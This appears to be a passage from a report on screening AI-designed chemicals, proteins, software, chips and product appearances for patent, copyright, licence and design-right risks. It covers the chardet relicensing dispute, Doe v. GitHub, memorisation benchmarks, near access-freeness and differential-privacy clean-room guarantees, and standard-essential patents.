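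Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *AI-designed OpenCRISPR-1 enables efficient targeted mutagenesis and prime editing in rice*, write that OpenCRISPR-1 expands freedom to operate and lets breeders innovate without conventional intellectual property barriers. Their experiments concern how well it edits rice, not which patents cover it. Profluent (2024) has filed for intellectual property on the editor and offers a free licence for commercial use. That licence can permit use under Profluent's own rights, but not under anyone else's.

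The older patents define Cas9 in several ways. Mewburn Ellis, a patent law firm, reviewed the main European ones in 2026. One, from the group led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, requires a naturally occurring Cas9. The Korean company ToolGen has one limited to *S. pyogenes* Cas9 and two that broadly cover delivering complexes of Cas9 and guide RNA into eukaryotic cells, the type found in plants and animals. In the United States, RPX's *CRISPR-Cas systems and methods for altering expression of gene products* reproduces a Broad Institute patent on altering gene expression in eukaryotic cells. The patent's first claim requires that the Cas9 protein and the guide RNA "do not naturally occur together".

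| What the claim requires | Does the distance from SpCas9 avoid it literally? |
| --- | --- |
| At least 90% identity to SpCas9 (invented example) | Yes |
| A naturally occurring Cas9 | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| *S. pyogenes* Cas9 | Probably, unless the patent defines this to include distant variants |
| A complex of Cas9 and guide RNA, delivered into eukaryotic cells | No, if "Cas9" includes designed proteins of the same type |
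| A Cas9 protein and guide RNA that do not naturally occur together | No, if "Cas9" includes designed proteins of the same type |

In the last case, being artificial counts against OpenCRISPR-1, because a protein that does not occur in nature cannot naturally occur together with a guide RNA. The main dispute would be over what "Cas9" means in each patent. Profluent describes its protein as "Cas9-like", with the typical architecture of a Type II Cas9, and Gupta and colleagues call their version OpenCas9. These names do not determine what the patents mean, but a patent owner would certainly quote them.

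The doctrine of equivalents could extend some of the narrower claims. Profluent calls the editor a "drop-in replacement" for many Cas9 procedures and reports that it works with standard SpCas9 guide RNAs. In rice, Gupta and colleagues found that it cut DNA at the same position as SpCas9 and produced very similar mutations. These results make the editor useful, but they also support an argument that it does the same job in the same way with the same result. Under *Festo*, that argument would be harder for an owner who had added "naturally occurring" to a claim to obtain a US patent. European courts use their own tests for equivalence.

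Sequence distance may help more in challenging a patent's validity. If an owner argues that a 2012 claim covers a protein hundreds of changes away from any natural one, the user can reply that the patent did not teach anyone how to make such proteins, as in *Amgen*. The owner might answer that a patent does not have to teach technology that nobody had yet invented. Which argument would win is hard to predict.

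The patents themselves are also unsettled. *A Bare Hope of a Result* (Sherkow, 2025) describes a 2017 US ruling that the Broad Institute's eukaryotic claims were distinct from those of the Doudna and Charpentier group. The ruling let the Broad Institute charge for licences, but the dispute has continued. Mewburn Ellis reports that in Europe, every founding patent relevant to eukaryotic or therapeutic use had been revoked or was still under challenge in spring 2026. ToolGen has nevertheless sued the drug company Vertex in Britain over an approved CRISPR therapy, so ignoring patents just because they are under challenge would be risky.

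Replacing the cutting protein also leaves other parts of a product unchanged. Gupta and colleagues put the new protein into PE6c, an existing prime editor that writes small changes into DNA without cutting both strands. They kept PE6c's evolved reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that copies the new sequence into the DNA. Any patent on that enzyme, or on prime editing itself, could still cover the result. OpenCRISPR-1 probably avoids some important patent claims, but its sequence alone does not establish freedom to operate.

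### Is chemistry still the easy case?

For compounds that someone has already named, Mulligan and Lee are still right that chemists can easily look up patents by formula. At the speed Shimizu and colleagues measured, checking a day's output of 250,000 molecules against a million known compounds would take just over three minutes.

This is less true for new compounds, which are the main reason to use a design agent. The screen then depends on a Markush index, and Andonian and colleagues note that comprehensive indexes are still almost entirely proprietary. Searching online may also be too slow. If each Markush search took ten seconds, screening 250,000 molecules would take 29 days, so screening every candidate would require a local copy of the index.

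Agents also make it harder to reuse patent searches. A chemist who spends two years improving one series of compounds gets to know the patents around its scaffold, while an agent may move to a new scaffold with almost every candidate. The 247,738 patent compounds that Shimizu and colleagues sampled to train their generator had 145,443 scaffolds, an average of fewer than two compounds each. If an agent's output were equally varied, searching once per scaffold would avoid less than half of the searches needed to check every compound separately.

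Exploring unfamiliar chemistry might help the agent avoid existing patents. At its most effective setting, the generator produced mostly molecules unlike the listed compounds, though broad patent claims could still cover some of these molecules. They also included more unusual scaffolds and varied widely in how closely they resembled typical drugs, so avoiding known compounds may mean accepting worse candidates.

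Even so, chemistry is easier to screen than software. A molecule has a definite structure, and once someone has indexed a Markush claim correctly, a program can check most of its requirements without interpreting prose. A sensible screen would look up every candidate by exact structure, run a Markush search before choosing a shortlist, and have a person read the closest claims before the agent makes anything. For proteins, it would also compare sequences and search separately for the intended function.

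## Screening software code

A screen for code has to look for three problems, and a single program can have all of them. Suppose a coding agent builds an online shop. It writes a 40-line routine that matches one in a public project, because its model memorised the routine during training. It adds a library but leaves out the licence text, which the licence requires anyone who distributes the library to include. It also writes three lines that open a new browser window when a visitor tries to leave, which is the patented method mentioned earlier. Assume that the patent is still in force.

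| Part of the shop | Problem | What could find it | Simplest remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised routine | Copied text | Duplicate detector | Write a different routine, or comply with the project's licence |
| Library | Broken licence terms | Licence scanner | Add the licence text |
| Extra window | Patented method | Search of patent claims | Remove the feature or license the patent |

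Copying code is often legal, because open-source licences give everyone permission to copy on certain conditions. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Copyleft licences such as the GPL also require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code under the same licence. The LGPL, a milder copyleft licence for libraries, allows programs under other licences to use the library. An agent should assume it can't copy public code that has no licence.

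### Duplicate detectors

A duplicate detector compares new code with an index of existing code. It splits each program into tokens, such as names, numbers and brackets, and ignores spacing and comments. Many detectors also replace every variable name with the same placeholder, so that renaming variables does not hide a copy. To build the index, the detector converts every run of, say, 50 consecutive tokens into a short value called a hash, and stores it with the run's location. To check a new program, it looks up the hash of each run, which stays fast even when the index is very large.

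GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, has a feature called code referencing that checks whether its suggestions match existing code. According to GitHub's documentation, it compares a suggestion and some surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub. Users can block matching suggestions or see links to the matching projects and their licences. The check does not cover private code or code published outside GitHub, so a suggestion with no match may still be a copy.

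The length of the run is a compromise between false alarms and missed copies. Short runs cause false alarms because thousands of programmers have independently written the same simple loop. With runs of 50 tokens, the method misses a copy if every stretch of 50 tokens contains a change, and an agent that tidies up its own code could easily make that many changes. The method also misses almost all copies that have been translated into another programming language.

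Other tools compare two whole programs. JPlag, which many universities use to detect plagiarism, looks for long matching runs of tokens and reports how much of the two programs they cover. If programs of a and b tokens have m tokens in matching runs, a common measure is

similarity = 2m / (a + b).

Two 20,000-token programs that share an exact copy of a 200-token function have a similarity of only 1%. A screen should therefore report the longest match as well as the percentage.

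LiCoEval, a 2024 benchmark by Xu, Gao, He and Zhou, measures how often models generate code so similar to an existing open-source function that independent creation is implausible. Even for the best of the 14 models tested, 0.88% to 2.01% of the code was this similar. Most of the models also failed to give the correct licence, especially for copyleft code. At those rates, an agent that wrote 1,000 functions would produce about 9 to 20 such copies. Newer models may do better or worse, so anyone building a screen should repeat the test on the model their agent uses.

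### Licence scanners

A licence scanner looks for licence texts, notices at the top of source files and the standard licence abbreviations that many projects use. It also reads the list of packages a program depends on, looks up each one's licence and compares the results with a policy. For example, a company might allow the MIT licence everywhere but ask a lawyer before distributing anything that contains GPL code.

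A licence scan would flag the library in the online shop but miss the memorised routine, because the model reproduced that code without its licence notice. A screen should therefore run the duplicate detector first, then check the licence of any project that matches. That licence can still be the wrong one if the project copied the routine from somewhere else. When the same routine appears in 30 projects under four licences, the screen should look for the oldest copy and have a person check the licence if it can't identify that copy.

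Neither tool would detect the patented window. A patent describes a method in prose, and programmers can implement that method in many ways that don't resemble any indexed code. To find the patent, the screen has to list what the program does and search for claims that cover it, as it would for any other design.

### *Doe v. GitHub*

In the best-known lawsuit over AI-generated code, programmers who had published open-source code on GitHub sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced code from its training data without the author's name, copyright notice or licence terms. Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, prohibits removing or altering this information in certain circumstances.

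The trial court dismissed the DMCA claim because the plaintiffs had not shown that Copilot's output was identical to their code. In September 2024 it allowed an immediate appeal, as Sinatra (2024) reported in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the dismissal on September 16, 2026. Judge Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) relies on the words "remove or alter". Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing the notice from an existing copy. This is roughly like typing out a page from memory without adding the author's name, rather than photocopying the page and cutting the name off.

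Typing out the page could still infringe copyright, and the court did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes. By then the complaint contained only the DMCA claim and two claims for breach of contract, and the contract claims were not part of the appeal. The court declined to consider an "input" theory of DMCA liability because the programmers had forfeited it. It accepted that a substantial risk of injury was enough for them to bring their DMCA claim.

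CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) welcomes the ruling but acknowledges that similarity can still be evidence that someone removed a notice. CCIA is a technology industry association that had filed a brief supporting the defendants. The ruling makes one kind of lawsuit against a company that ships an agent's code harder to win. It is not a good reason to stop checking for copied code, since the company may still infringe the copyright or break the licence.

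### The rewrite of chardet

Another dispute in 2026 concerned an AI-assisted rewrite of chardet, a Python library that guesses the character encoding of a text. The rewrite contained almost none of the original code. Mark Pilgrim converted Mozilla's encoding detector to Python and released it as chardet under the LGPL in 2006. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. The LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes a 2021 comment in which Blanchard regretted that there was no way to change the licence.

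On March 2, 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite made with Anthropic's Claude, under the MIT licence. It kept the old name and public interface so that other programs could switch to it easily. Two days later, Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Pilgrim argued that the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the LGPL code, so the rewrite was not a clean-room implementation, and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

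Blanchard agreed that it was not a traditional clean room, but replied that a clean room is only a means of making sure that new code does not derive from old code. He had started in an empty repository, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, and reviewed the results. He then compared the versions with JPlag. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, reports the figures:

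| Versions compared | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| 7.0.0 and the release before it | At most 1.29% |
| 7.0.0 and version 1.1 | At most 0.64% |
| Other pairs of releases | Mostly 80–93% |

According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), the new version also replaces the old detection modules with a sequence of 12 stages and, when compiled, is 41 times faster than version 6.0.0.

The low score is good evidence that Claude copied little text, but it does not prove that the new code is independent. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score low, although most people would say it derived from the original. To win in court, Pilgrim would have to identify original expression from the old versions that survives in the new one. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current GPL and LGPL, wrote in late March that as far as he knew nobody had done so, and that he saw no basis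 for requiring the new version to use the LGPL. Fontana seems to be right on the published evidence.

Awkwardly for Blanchard, Willison found in the project's published plan that Claude had looked at a file from the existing code, a list of character sets and their properties. This may not matter much, because such a list is largely facts, which copyright does not protect. Blanchard would have a much weaker case if Claude had opened the old detection code instead.

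Fontana had a different doubt about the MIT licence, and questioned whether code written almost entirely by AI has any copyright to license. This was in a discussion on Fedora's legal mailing list started by Beasley (2026), who packages chardet for the Fedora version of Linux. On March 24 Blanchard switched to 0BSD, a licence that does not require users to keep a notice. This may settle Fontana's doubt, but it does not answer Pilgrim, because Blanchard can't give away rights that belong to someone else.

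The dispute does not seem to have reached court. Beasley noted that Fedora could stay on version 6.0.0 for quite a while. In July, Anavi (2026) proposed updating to 7.x in a set of tools for building embedded Linux systems, and a reviewer objected that the previous licence was clearly the LGPL, not MIT. Other projects have started to protect themselves. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that the developers of Linux for Apple's newer Macs changed their licence after spotting what they saw as AI-assisted "license laundering". The GPL will help them only if such rewrites count as copies or derivatives, because it does not bind anyone who creates an independent work.

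An ordinary screen would have cleared chardet 7.0.0, because a duplicate detector would find very little matching code and a licence scanner would detect "MIT" or "0BSD" and approve it. A screen would need information about how the code was written to detect the dispute. It could flag any package whose licence has become more permissive since the last version, and an agent could use version 6.0.0 under the LGPL until someone has investigated.

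### Can a model trained on the original be a clean room?

In a traditional clean room, one team studies the original program and writes a specification. Another team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the specification. Willison gives the example of Compaq, which cloned the basic software of IBM's personal computer this way in 1982. If the two programs are similar, the separation is evidence that the second team worked independently.

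In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker notes that nobody can fully shield a developer from public code, and suggests that AI can help as a neutral actor between the people who write the specification and those who write the program. But the AI is neutral only if it hasn't seen the original code either. Willison thinks it very likely that Anthropic trained Claude on chardet, though outsiders can't confirm this.

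A clean room provides evidence that a program was written independently of the original, which a model trained on the original can't provide. The model's output doesn't necessarily infringe, though. The user can still argue, as Blanchard essentially does, that the new program is not substantially similar to the protected parts of the old one. But if the programs do turn out to be similar, a real clean-room team can explain a matching function as a coincidence, while someone who used a model trained on the original can hardly do so.

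An AI clean room is more plausible for code that the model cannot have seen, such as a company's private code or a program first published after the training data ends. A reviewer would have to confirm from the agent's log that it never opened the original while working, including through a web search. For older public code, a tester could ask the model to write out the original without any tools. That would rule out a clean room if the model succeeded, though another prompt might still bring out memorised code after a failed attempt.

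### Near access-freeness

Some researchers have looked for mathematical limits on copying that cover everything a model writes, so that nobody has to check each output against a list of works. Such limits would be especially useful for copyright, because no complete list of copyrighted works exists.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a limit called near access-freeness (NAF) in 2023. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, examines it in detail. Let p(y | x) be the probability that a model responds to prompt x with output y. For each copyrighted work c, let safe_c be a model that had no access to c during training. The model p is k-near access-free if, for every work c, prompt x and output y,

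log₂ [p(y | x) / safe_c(y | x)] ≤ k.

In words, the model is never more than 2^k times as likely to produce an output as a model that never saw the work. It follows that

p(output similar to c | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_c(output similar to c | x),

where "similar" means substantially similar in the legal sense. If k is 10 and the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of reproducing a routine, the real model has a chance of at most about one in a billion.

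One way to build such a model is to split the training data into two halves and train a model on each, q₁ and q₂. The combined model uses the smaller of their two probabilities for each output:

p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If only one half of the data contains a routine, the model trained on the other half is unlikely to write it, so the combined model should be unlikely to write it too. The value of k depends on the prompt and is at most −log₂ Z(x). When the two models agree on half of their probability, Z is 0.5 and k is at most 1, so no output becomes more than twice as likely as it was under either model.

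Cohen proves that this method can fail completely. Suppose the first model has memorised a routine c and always writes c when a programmer describes what c does. The second model was not trained on c and would write it by chance once in a trillion attempts.

| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Smaller of the two | Divided by Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine c | 1 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 | Almost 1 | 0 | 0 |

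The combined model writes c every time, because c is the only output with a nonzero probability in both models. For this prompt k is about 40, so the guarantee allows c to be a trillion times as likely as in the safe model, which places no limit on how often the combined model writes it. The programmer did nothing wrong, since the prompt described only an idea and copyright does not protect ideas.

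Requiring the same small k for every prompt does not solve the problem either, because a user can ask many questions. Suppose, for example, that a model answers every prompt with a 0 or a 1, and the safe model does so by tossing a fair coin. With k = 0.1, the real model is allowed to give one of the answers about 53.6% of the time. If the more frequent answer matches a bit of the training data, a user who asks about a thousand times and takes the majority answer will learn that bit with 99% probability. With enough questions, the user can recover the whole dataset.

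Real models are not built like this, and Cohen accepts that NAF may be useful in practice. However, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi tested a version of it on image models and found weaknesses. A prompt that contained only a picture's original caption produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time, and repeated attempts raised this to 13.64%. Cohen considers this good but not conclusive evidence, because they had modified NAF.

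Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that copying a work is not legally excused just because the copier could have got the same thing elsewhere. Cohen agrees. If a model trained on a routine reproduces it, a court will disregard how a hypothetical safe model would have behaved. A guarantee of this kind is therefore useful only because it makes copying less likely.

### Cohen's clean-room guarantee

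Cohen proposes a guarantee that covers the user's finished work, however many prompts it took. It protects "blameless" users, who would be very unlikely to copy if they worked with a clean model.

Let D be the training data. Let τ(E) be the probability that the user's finished work has some property E when the developer trains the model on D. Let τ₋c(E) be the same probability when the developer first removes the work c and everything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, for every copyrighted work c and whatever the user already knows,

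τ₋c(similar to c, or to a copyrighted work that D gives no access to) ≤ β.

A training method is (κ, β)-clean if, for every β-blameless user,

τ(similar to any copyrighted work) ≤ κ.

If a user would copy with probability at most β in a clean room, that user copies with probability at most κ in reality.

Differentially private training can meet this standard. Such training limits the influence of each work, usually by capping how much any one example can change the model and adding random noise. For two datasets D and D′ that differ by a single work, and any set S of possible models,

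Pr[model from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model from D′ is in S] + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the less a single work can matter. This gives little protection if the same routine appears in a thousand training files, so Cohen also requires the data to be "golden", which means that at most one item may contain or derive from any given copyrighted work. If D gives access to N copyrighted works, the training method is then (κ, β)-clean for

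κ = (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ.

Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The table uses the lower figure and ignores δ.

| Copyrighted works in the data | Highest risk of copying, ε = 1 | Highest risk of copying, ε = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | 0.15% |
| 200,000 | 0.05% | 3% |
| 10 million | 2.7% | No guarantee |

With β at 10⁻⁶, every risk would be a thousand times higher. For ε = 1, the highest risk would be 2.7% with 10,000 works and 54% with 200,000, and there would be no guarantee in the other cases. Cohen's own example, with 200,000 works and ε = 5, is too optimistic. It gives a β of about 10⁻⁶ for a user who accepts a 10% risk, but the formula requires about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

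An agent also produces many finished works. At a risk of 0.15% each, 10,000 programs could include up to 15 copies on average. The true number would probably be much lower, because the formula adds up the risk for every work in the data, including works unrelated to the program.

Golden data are a bigger obstacle. Chardet began as a conversion of Mozilla's detector, so a golden dataset could contain Mozilla's version or one LGPL release of chardet, but not both. Neither removing exact duplicates nor having a licence for every copy would meet this requirement. Cohen considers a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items feasible but expensive, and one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch "hopeless". A developer could fine-tune an existing model on a small golden dataset, but the guarantee would not stop the model from reproducing code it had memorised before fine-tuning.

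Nobody can check whether a user is blameless, and a probability of 10⁻⁹ is too small to measure by testing. Coding agents raise a further problem because they read other people's code while they work. An agent that finds a routine online and pastes it into a program would do the same with a clean model, so it is not blameless and the guarantee does not apply to it. A developer who used differentially private training would still need a duplicate detector to catch this kind of copying.

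Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran argue that privacy is a poor substitute for copyright law. They say that limiting the influence of every work is too strict because it also restricts ideas, public-domain works and fair use. They also say it is too lenient when the same expression appears in many files. Cohen accepts both points, chooses to be too strict rather than too lenient, and uses golden data to address repeated expression.

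Even a valid guarantee might not protect a user in court, because US copyright law generally holds people liable even if they didn't mean to copy. Cohen therefore proposes that the model's provider should pay when the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts could determine this by examining the data, without reconstructing how the user worked.

### Why the guarantees do not extend to patents

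The mathematics of differential privacy applies to any outcome, including "the program meets every element of this patent claim", so removing the patent from the training data would change the probability of that outcome very little. This is reassuring for copyright, because a model that has never seen a long routine is very unlikely to write the same one. But the probability of infringing a patent may be high even if the model has never seen it. For example, if a user asks for a window that opens when visitors leave a page, such a model will infringe a patent on that feature almost every time.

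A clean room has the same weakness. Its specification passes on the ideas behind a program but not the code, because copyright protects the code and not the ideas. But a patent can cover the method in the specification, and the second team will then build what the patent claims. Independent creation is no defence to patent infringement, so the team infringes even if it never saw the patent or the original program.

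Rewriting code can create a patent problem. Some open-source licences, including Apache 2.0, also license any contributors' patents that the contributed code would otherwise infringe. An agent that rewrites an Apache-licensed library to avoid its conditions may lose that patent licence while still using the patented method. Keeping the original library and including its notices would be safer.

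## Screening chips and physical products

Digital chips start out as code, so an agent that designs one can copy protected text just as a software agent can. Engineers usually write this code in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Programs turn the Verilog into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them, and then into a layout, the shapes that a factory will form on the silicon. The layout no longer describes what the circuit does, so finding the relevant patents is harder than for software.

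### What chip-design agents produce

The ChipOmni agent covers this whole process. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that it had progressed in three stages from a minimal processor to the layout of a small system on a chip. The agent also designs analog circuits such as amplifiers and oscillators, and solved all 30 tasks in one analog benchmark.

Chip companies already use AI for parts of chip design. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, Synopsys's AI optimiser has contributed to more than 100 production chips, and Google DeepMind's AlphaChip has produced layouts for three generations of Google's AI processors. People still guide most commercial projects. Bloomberg Law's *Cadence Touts AI as Way to Speed Design, Cope With Labor Crunch* (2026) reported that Cadence presents the agent it launched in February 2026 as an assistant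 to engineers.

Some agents also test their designs on real hardware. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals and approved the work while agents designed a processor and tested it in simulation and on an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire by loading a file. The project's records list 115 simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and four runs on a board. Loading a patented circuit design onto the board probably counts as making the circuit, although simulating it normally doesn't. The patent search should therefore come before the first board test, which may be months before anyone orders chips from a factory.

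### The rights at each level

| What the right covers | Right | Does independent creation avoid it? | What a screen can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verilog code | Copyright | Yes | Similarity to known code |
| Arrangement of shapes on the chip | Layout right | Yes | Where each block came from |
| A circuit and how it operates | Patent | No | The circuit and its simulated behaviour |
| A method of designing circuits | Patent | No | The agent's log |
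| A method of manufacturing chips | Patent | No | Assurances from the factory |
| Appearance of a product | Registered design or US design patent | No | Pictures in the registers |

US law has protected chip layouts since 1984. The protection lasts ten years, and the owner has to register the layout within two years of first selling the chip. Competitors may not copy the layout, but they may take the chip apart and use what they learn in an original layout. *China Tightens Chip Design Rules, Raises Bar for IP Protection* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that China is broadening its version of this right and adding punitive damages. An agent is unlikely to recreate someone else's layout by chance, because a layout reflects thousands of small choices. The main risk is that it reuses a block from elsewhere, and a record of the files it used should reveal most such cases.

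Patents on design methods are more awkward, because the agent may infringe them by doing its job. Bell Semiconductor's *Complaint for Patent Infringement*, filed against the chip company Ampere in 2022, alleges that Ampere used two patented design methods to produce its Altra Max processor. The *Complaint* in another 2022 lawsuit concerns a patented way of placing dummy metal, which designers add to empty areas of a layout to keep the chip's surface even during manufacturing. The placement matters because dummy metal slows signals if it is too close to the wires that carry them.

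Suppose a claim of this kind requires the software to fill the spaces next to the clock wires last. Two programs could produce identical layouts, but only the one that filled those spaces last would use the patented method. A screen has to compare such claims with the steps the agent took. If some of those steps happen inside a commercial design tool, the company may have to ask the tool's supplier about them.

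The factory mostly chooses the manufacturing methods. GlobalFoundries once sued TSMC and others over 16 manufacturing patents, and the companies settled by licensing their patents to each other, according to Mondaq. A start-up with no patents to trade can't settle this way. Importing a chip made by a patented process can also infringe, so the start-up should ask its factory to promise to cover any infringement claims.

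### Models that reproduce protected Verilog

Public Verilog includes code that its owners probably never meant to release. In *Free and Fair Hardware*, Bush, DeLorenzo and colleagues (2025) found that repositories with open-source licences contained more than 2,000 files carrying proprietary notices from companies such as Intel. Some of the files appeared to contain encryption keys.

They used these files to test whether language models reproduce protected code. For each of 100 files, they removed the comments and gave each model the first 20% of the code, up to 64 words. They counted a violation if the model's output had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a protected file. The violation rate was 15% for VeriGen, a model fine-tuned on Verilog from GitHub and textbooks, and 9% for the same model before fine-tuning.

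Bush and colleagues then built a cleaner training set. They started with 1.3 million Verilog files and kept the 608,180 from repositories with open licences. After they removed duplicates, files with syntax errors and files with proprietary notices, 222,624 remained. They trained a small Llama model on these files and named it FreeV. After training, its violation rate was 3%, up from 2%, and it solved 36.0% of test problems within ten attempts, up from 25.9%.

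The experiment does not show that filtering caused the whole gap between 15% and 3%, because FreeV started from a model that copied less. Training added one violation per 100 prompts for FreeV and six for VeriGen, but that difference could easily be chance, and the two models' training differed in other ways too. A better test would train the same model on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered set also includes code under the GPL, so FreeV could still reproduce code without following its licence. Removing proprietary files is still clearly sensible and takes little effort. *OpenRTLSet* (2026) offers another 131,000 Verilog modules for training, and warns that earlier collections do not guarantee licences that allow commercial use.

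A model may also reveal secret designs if a company trains it on its own code and then lets outsiders use it. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLeaky*, fine-tuned a Llama model on 703 of their own unpublished circuit modules, along with a public dataset. They then gave it the same instructions as in training and compared its output with the originals:

- **Structure.** Depending on the training settings, up to 38% of the outputs were at least 60% similar to the original in the structure of their code.
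- **Function.** A commercial equivalence checker compared the circuits at their ports and storage elements. On average, between 18% and 47% of these points matched.

A match in function is weak evidence of copying, because the prompt describes what the circuit should do. In a separate test with less detailed prompts, the best model wrote a module at least 80% equivalent to the original in 15.6% of attempts. A model trained the same way without the secret modules did so in 10.8%, so most of these matches would probably have occurred without access to the originals.

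The team also tried hiding parts of the code behind a secret key before training. This reduced the functional match by about 10 percentage points on average, but the model also wrote worse circuits.

Screening by text comparison misses rewritten copies, while screening by functional comparison flags independent work. The review *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025) recommends combining functional similarity with records of where code came from. Those records matter most when two modules implement a standard interface, because the modules have to behave alike.

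### Describing an optimised design

A patent search starts from a list of the design's features. The processor agent that Krishna and colleagues built makes that list fairly easy to compile, because it writes a design proposal and updates it as the work proceeds. The proposal names the pipeline stages and explains how results pass between them, in much the same terms as a patent might. A screen should still cover the final Verilog, since the agent added its fast multiplier while trying to raise the clock rate. The multiplier combines a technique that Andrew Booth published in 1951 with one that Chris Wallace published in 1964. Nobody can still have a patent on the basic techniques, but someone might have one on a particular way of dividing the work into four stages.

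Other designs have no such description. Tom's Hardware reports that a Berkeley system took two days to invent a new rule for deciding which data a processor's cache should discard. The rule exists as code, but it has no established name to search for. Researchers at Princeton use AI to design high-frequency amplifiers. If such a design has an irregular patch of metal where an engineer would have drawn a coil, it is hard to say whether the patch meets a claim to "a coil with two turns". The designer can't explain what the shape was meant to be, because an optimiser chose it for its measured performance.

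A screen can recover part of the missing description. Before a chip goes to the factory, standard software extracts the netlist from the layout and checks it against the intended circuit. The screen could search this netlist for familiar circuits, such as adders and oscillators, then simulate the remaining parts and have a language model describe what they do. If the screen can't identify a part, it should mark that part as unsearched, because a search based on a wrong description would find the wrong patents.

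The same problem arises with mechanical parts. An optimiser asked for a light, strong bracket may produce a branching shape that no patent describes in words. A claim to "a plurality of ribs connecting two mounting points" might still cover it.

### Claims that depend on a measurement

Some patent claims can't be checked just by looking at the design, however well it is described. Two patents that the company VLSI asserted against Intel concern how a chip manages the voltage of its memory and how processors share power, according to Futurum Group's *Big Stakes in Tumultuous VLSI vs. Intel $2.8B Patent Infringement Case*. Voltages depend on how the chip operates, so a screen may need to simulate the chip under the conditions the claim specifies.

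Simulation also has a margin of error. Suppose a claim covers an amplifier that uses less than 2 milliwatts, and a simulation of the agent's amplifier predicts 2.1 milliwatts. Chips from the same factory vary slightly. If their power use follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 milliwatts, about 16% of the chips, or 160,000 in a production run of a million, will meet that element of the claim, although the simulated design does not. To keep the expected number below one, the average power use would have to be about 2.48 milliwatts.

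Running a simulation can also take much longer than reading a claim. If a search returned 200 claims with measured properties and each required an hour of simulation, checking one design would take 200 hours of computing. The screen should therefore check each claim's other elements first and simulate only when none of them is clearly absent from the design.

### The appearance of a product

Unlike patents on inventions, design rights have no list of elements. In the EU, a product infringes if it gives an informed user the same overall impression as the registered design. In the US, it infringes if an ordinary buyer would think the two designs were substantially the same. Leaving out one feature of the registered design is therefore not enough to avoid infringement. A screen would have to produce images of the product from several angles and compare them with the pictures in the registers.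 The next section includes test results for design rights.

A registered EU design covers the same appearance on any kind of product, so the owner of a car's registered design can also stop someone from selling a toy version, while a US design patent covers only the kind of article it names. EU law doesn't protect features that follow solely from a technical function, and it protects a part of a larger product only if the part stays visible in normal use. EU design law therefore doesn't protect a chip sealed inside a phone, but it can protect the phone's case.

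Copyright also protects buildings. Law360's *AI-Powered Architects Must Be Wary Of IP Risks* reports that experts warn AI-generated plans could infringe copyright if they mimic existing ones.

### Standard-essential patents

Some patents are impossible to avoid if a product has to follow a technical standard. A 5G phone must send signals in the form that the standard prescribes, so a patent on that form, called a standard-essential patent, covers every compatible phone. Standards bodies generally ask their members to declare patents that may be essential. ETSI, the European telecommunications body, publishes these declarations in a database, so in this case the owners themselves provide a list.

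Many of the patents on these lists turn out not to be essential. In *3G Cellular Standards and Patents*, Goodman and Myers (2005) had experts assess patents declared essential to third-generation mobile networks. The experts considered only about 21% of the patent families (groups of patents on the same invention) essential. A 2010 review by the consultancy Fairfield Resources put the share for fourth-generation networks at about half. Both figures are based on expert opinion, not court rulings.

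Owners have good reasons to declare too many patents. ETSI doesn't check whether a patent is essential, and an owner who fails to declare one may have trouble enforcing it later. A long list also helps in licence negotiations. Some owners declare patents before the standard is final, and the final version may not use their inventions.

The lists can also be incomplete. Companies that don't belong to a standards body usually have no duty to declare patents to it, and some bodies accept a general promise to license without a list of patents. Even members may leave patents out. In the 1990s Rambus belonged to the body that sets standards for memory chips but did not disclose patent applications that it later relied on to sue manufacturers. In 2003 the Federal Circuit overturned a fraud verdict against Rambus, partly because the body's disclosure rules were vague.

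A screen should therefore add the declared patents to its search results and check their claims like any others. If 21% of declared patent families are essential, a list of 1,000 would include 790 that a product can avoid while following the standard. The product might still infringe some of those 790 because of its designer's choices. A product can't avoid an essential patent without departing from the standard. The owner has often promised to license the patent on fair and reasonable terms, so the agent should report that the product needs a licence instead of looking for an alternative.

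### One mistake in thousands of chips

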